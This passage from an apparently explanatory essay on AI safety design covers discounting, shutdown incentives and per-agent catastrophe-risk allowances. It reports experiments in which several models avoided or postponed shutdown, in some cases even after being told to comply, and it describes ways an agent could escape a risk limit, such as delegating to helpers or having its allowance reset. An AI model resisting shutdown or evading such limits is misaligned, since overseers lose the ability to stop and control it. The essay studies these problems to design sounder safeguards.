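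The undiscounted limit raises its own shutdown problem, because the agent gives late catastrophes as much weight as early ones. If the limit covers only catastrophes that the agent causes, switching the agent off usually removes the remaining risk, so the limit gives it no reason to resist. But if the limit covers every catastrophe, an agent guarding a dam might calculate that the dam is less safe without it, and it would then have a reason to stay on even if γ_r were lowered.

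### What shutdown tests have found

Tests on current models show resistance to shutdown but don't isolate patience as the cause. In an experiment reviewed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When told to comply, o3 avoided it 2% of the time, GPT-5 0% and Grok 4 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down.

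In *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tested seven models on coding and computer tasks, models that refused a scheduled shutdown usually prioritized the task. One model, Kimi, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still put it off, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". That may not be the real cause, but if it is, moderate discounting wouldn't help much, since a reward three steps away keeps 73% of its value even at a discount factor of 0.9.

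None of these tests varied the discount factor in training and then measured resistance to shutdown. The link between patience and shutdown resistance in language models therefore rests on theorems about preferences, and a model trained with a discount may not adopt it as a preference. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which removes a training incentive for long schemes but can't guarantee that the model won't pursue one for other reasons.

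### Whose allowance

A designer who wants to limit the risk of catastrophe over a whole deployment has to decide what the allowance covers. The next table shows the case where each agent uses its full allowance and the risks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 copies share one 1% allowance | 1% |
| 100 copies have 0.01% each | 1% |
| 100 copies have 1% each | 63% |
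| One copy gets a new 1% allowance every day for a year | 97% |

The last two cases repeat the factory controller's mistake of renewing its allowance with every plan. A language-model agent's allowance can be renewed without replanning, because an operator can start another copy or restart an old one in seconds.

Fixed shares are simple, but they waste whatever the cautious copies don't use, and the operator must know in advance how many copies will run. A shared account is more flexible, but each copy would have to reserve the risk of an action before taking it. Otherwise, two copies that both see 0.3% remaining could together use 0.6%. Helpers that an agent starts for part of a job should draw on the same account, or the agent could escape the limit by delegating.

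The record of the remaining allowance has to survive restarts. Some agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes one method that resets the working text to the original prompt plus that summary. An allowance written only in the prompt would return to its starting value at each reset. Keeping the record outside the agent is safer, because neither a reset nor the agent can change it there. The operator also has to decide whether a new version of the model inherits the record, which it should if the same people are exposed to the danger.

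The safety limit should cover the whole period in which an agent's actions can cause harm, including the time after the agent stops running. An agent that runs for a month may leave software in use for ten years. The objective should therefore count an action's entire future risk against the limit when the agent takes the action, with no discount for delay.

Such an account requires a risk estimate for every consequential action, and the constrained training methods for language models don't provide one. Their cost models score how harmful a response looks, not how likely an action is to cause a catastrophe. Copies of one model would probably also share the same errors, so if they underestimated a hazard, their combined risk could exceed the limit while their shared account still showed unused risk allowance.
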